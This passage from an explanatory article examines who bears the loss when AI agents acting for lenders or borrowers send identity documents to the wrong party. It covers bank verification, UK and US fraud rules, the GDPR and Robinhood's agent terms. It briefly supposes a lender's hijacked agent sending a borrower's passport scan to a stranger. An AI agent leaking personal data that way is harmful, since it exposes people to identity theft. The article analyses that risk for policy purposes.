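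If her own agent sent the documents, the dispute would depend on what she had allowed. American Banker's panel of industry leaders faced the same problem with payments. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant lists four things a bank has to confirm: the right human, the right agent, permission to act, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. A signed permission can show that the agent was allowed to act, but evidence of what the customer meant is harder to get. Chris Ward of the bank Truist built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish their activity from Ward's.

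### Who bears the loss

The main rules on reimbursing fraud victims cover money and don't seem to treat a stolen document as a loss. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most customers tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. A borrower who sends a passport scan hasn't made a transfer, so she has nothing to claim. In the US, Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers out of her account. It could help if a thief used her documents to break into the account, but it doesn't compensate her for the stolen documents themselves.

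A thief is more likely to use them to borrow in her name. She generally wouldn't owe that debt, because she never agreed to it, but she would have to convince the other lender and the credit bureaus of that. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets victims of identity theft have fraudulent debts blocked from their credit reports and obtain copies of the thief's application. This repairs her record but doesn't compensate her for the weeks it may take.

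Data protection law comes closer to covering the documents themselves. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage caused when a firm breaks the rules, including its duty to keep personal data secure. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate. A European borrower could use both points against a lender whose hijacked agent sent her documents to a stranger. If the caller was an impostor, she might have no claim against the lender, because the lender may have done nothing wrong. The signed request matters most here, since it may be her only proof that the caller was the lender's agent.

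Responsibility is least clear when the borrower's own agent made the mistake. The trading firm Robinhood lets customers' agents place orders but requires the customers to accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It also keeps the money in a separate account, lets customers set spending limits and provides a button that shuts the agent off. A provider of personal agents could write a similar term about documents, but the borrower can't cap the loss from a passport scan in advance the way she can with a trading account. Athinathan says regulators still have to agree on who is responsible when an agent fails or enables fraud, and Ward expects new rules to come only through "a new set of accidents".
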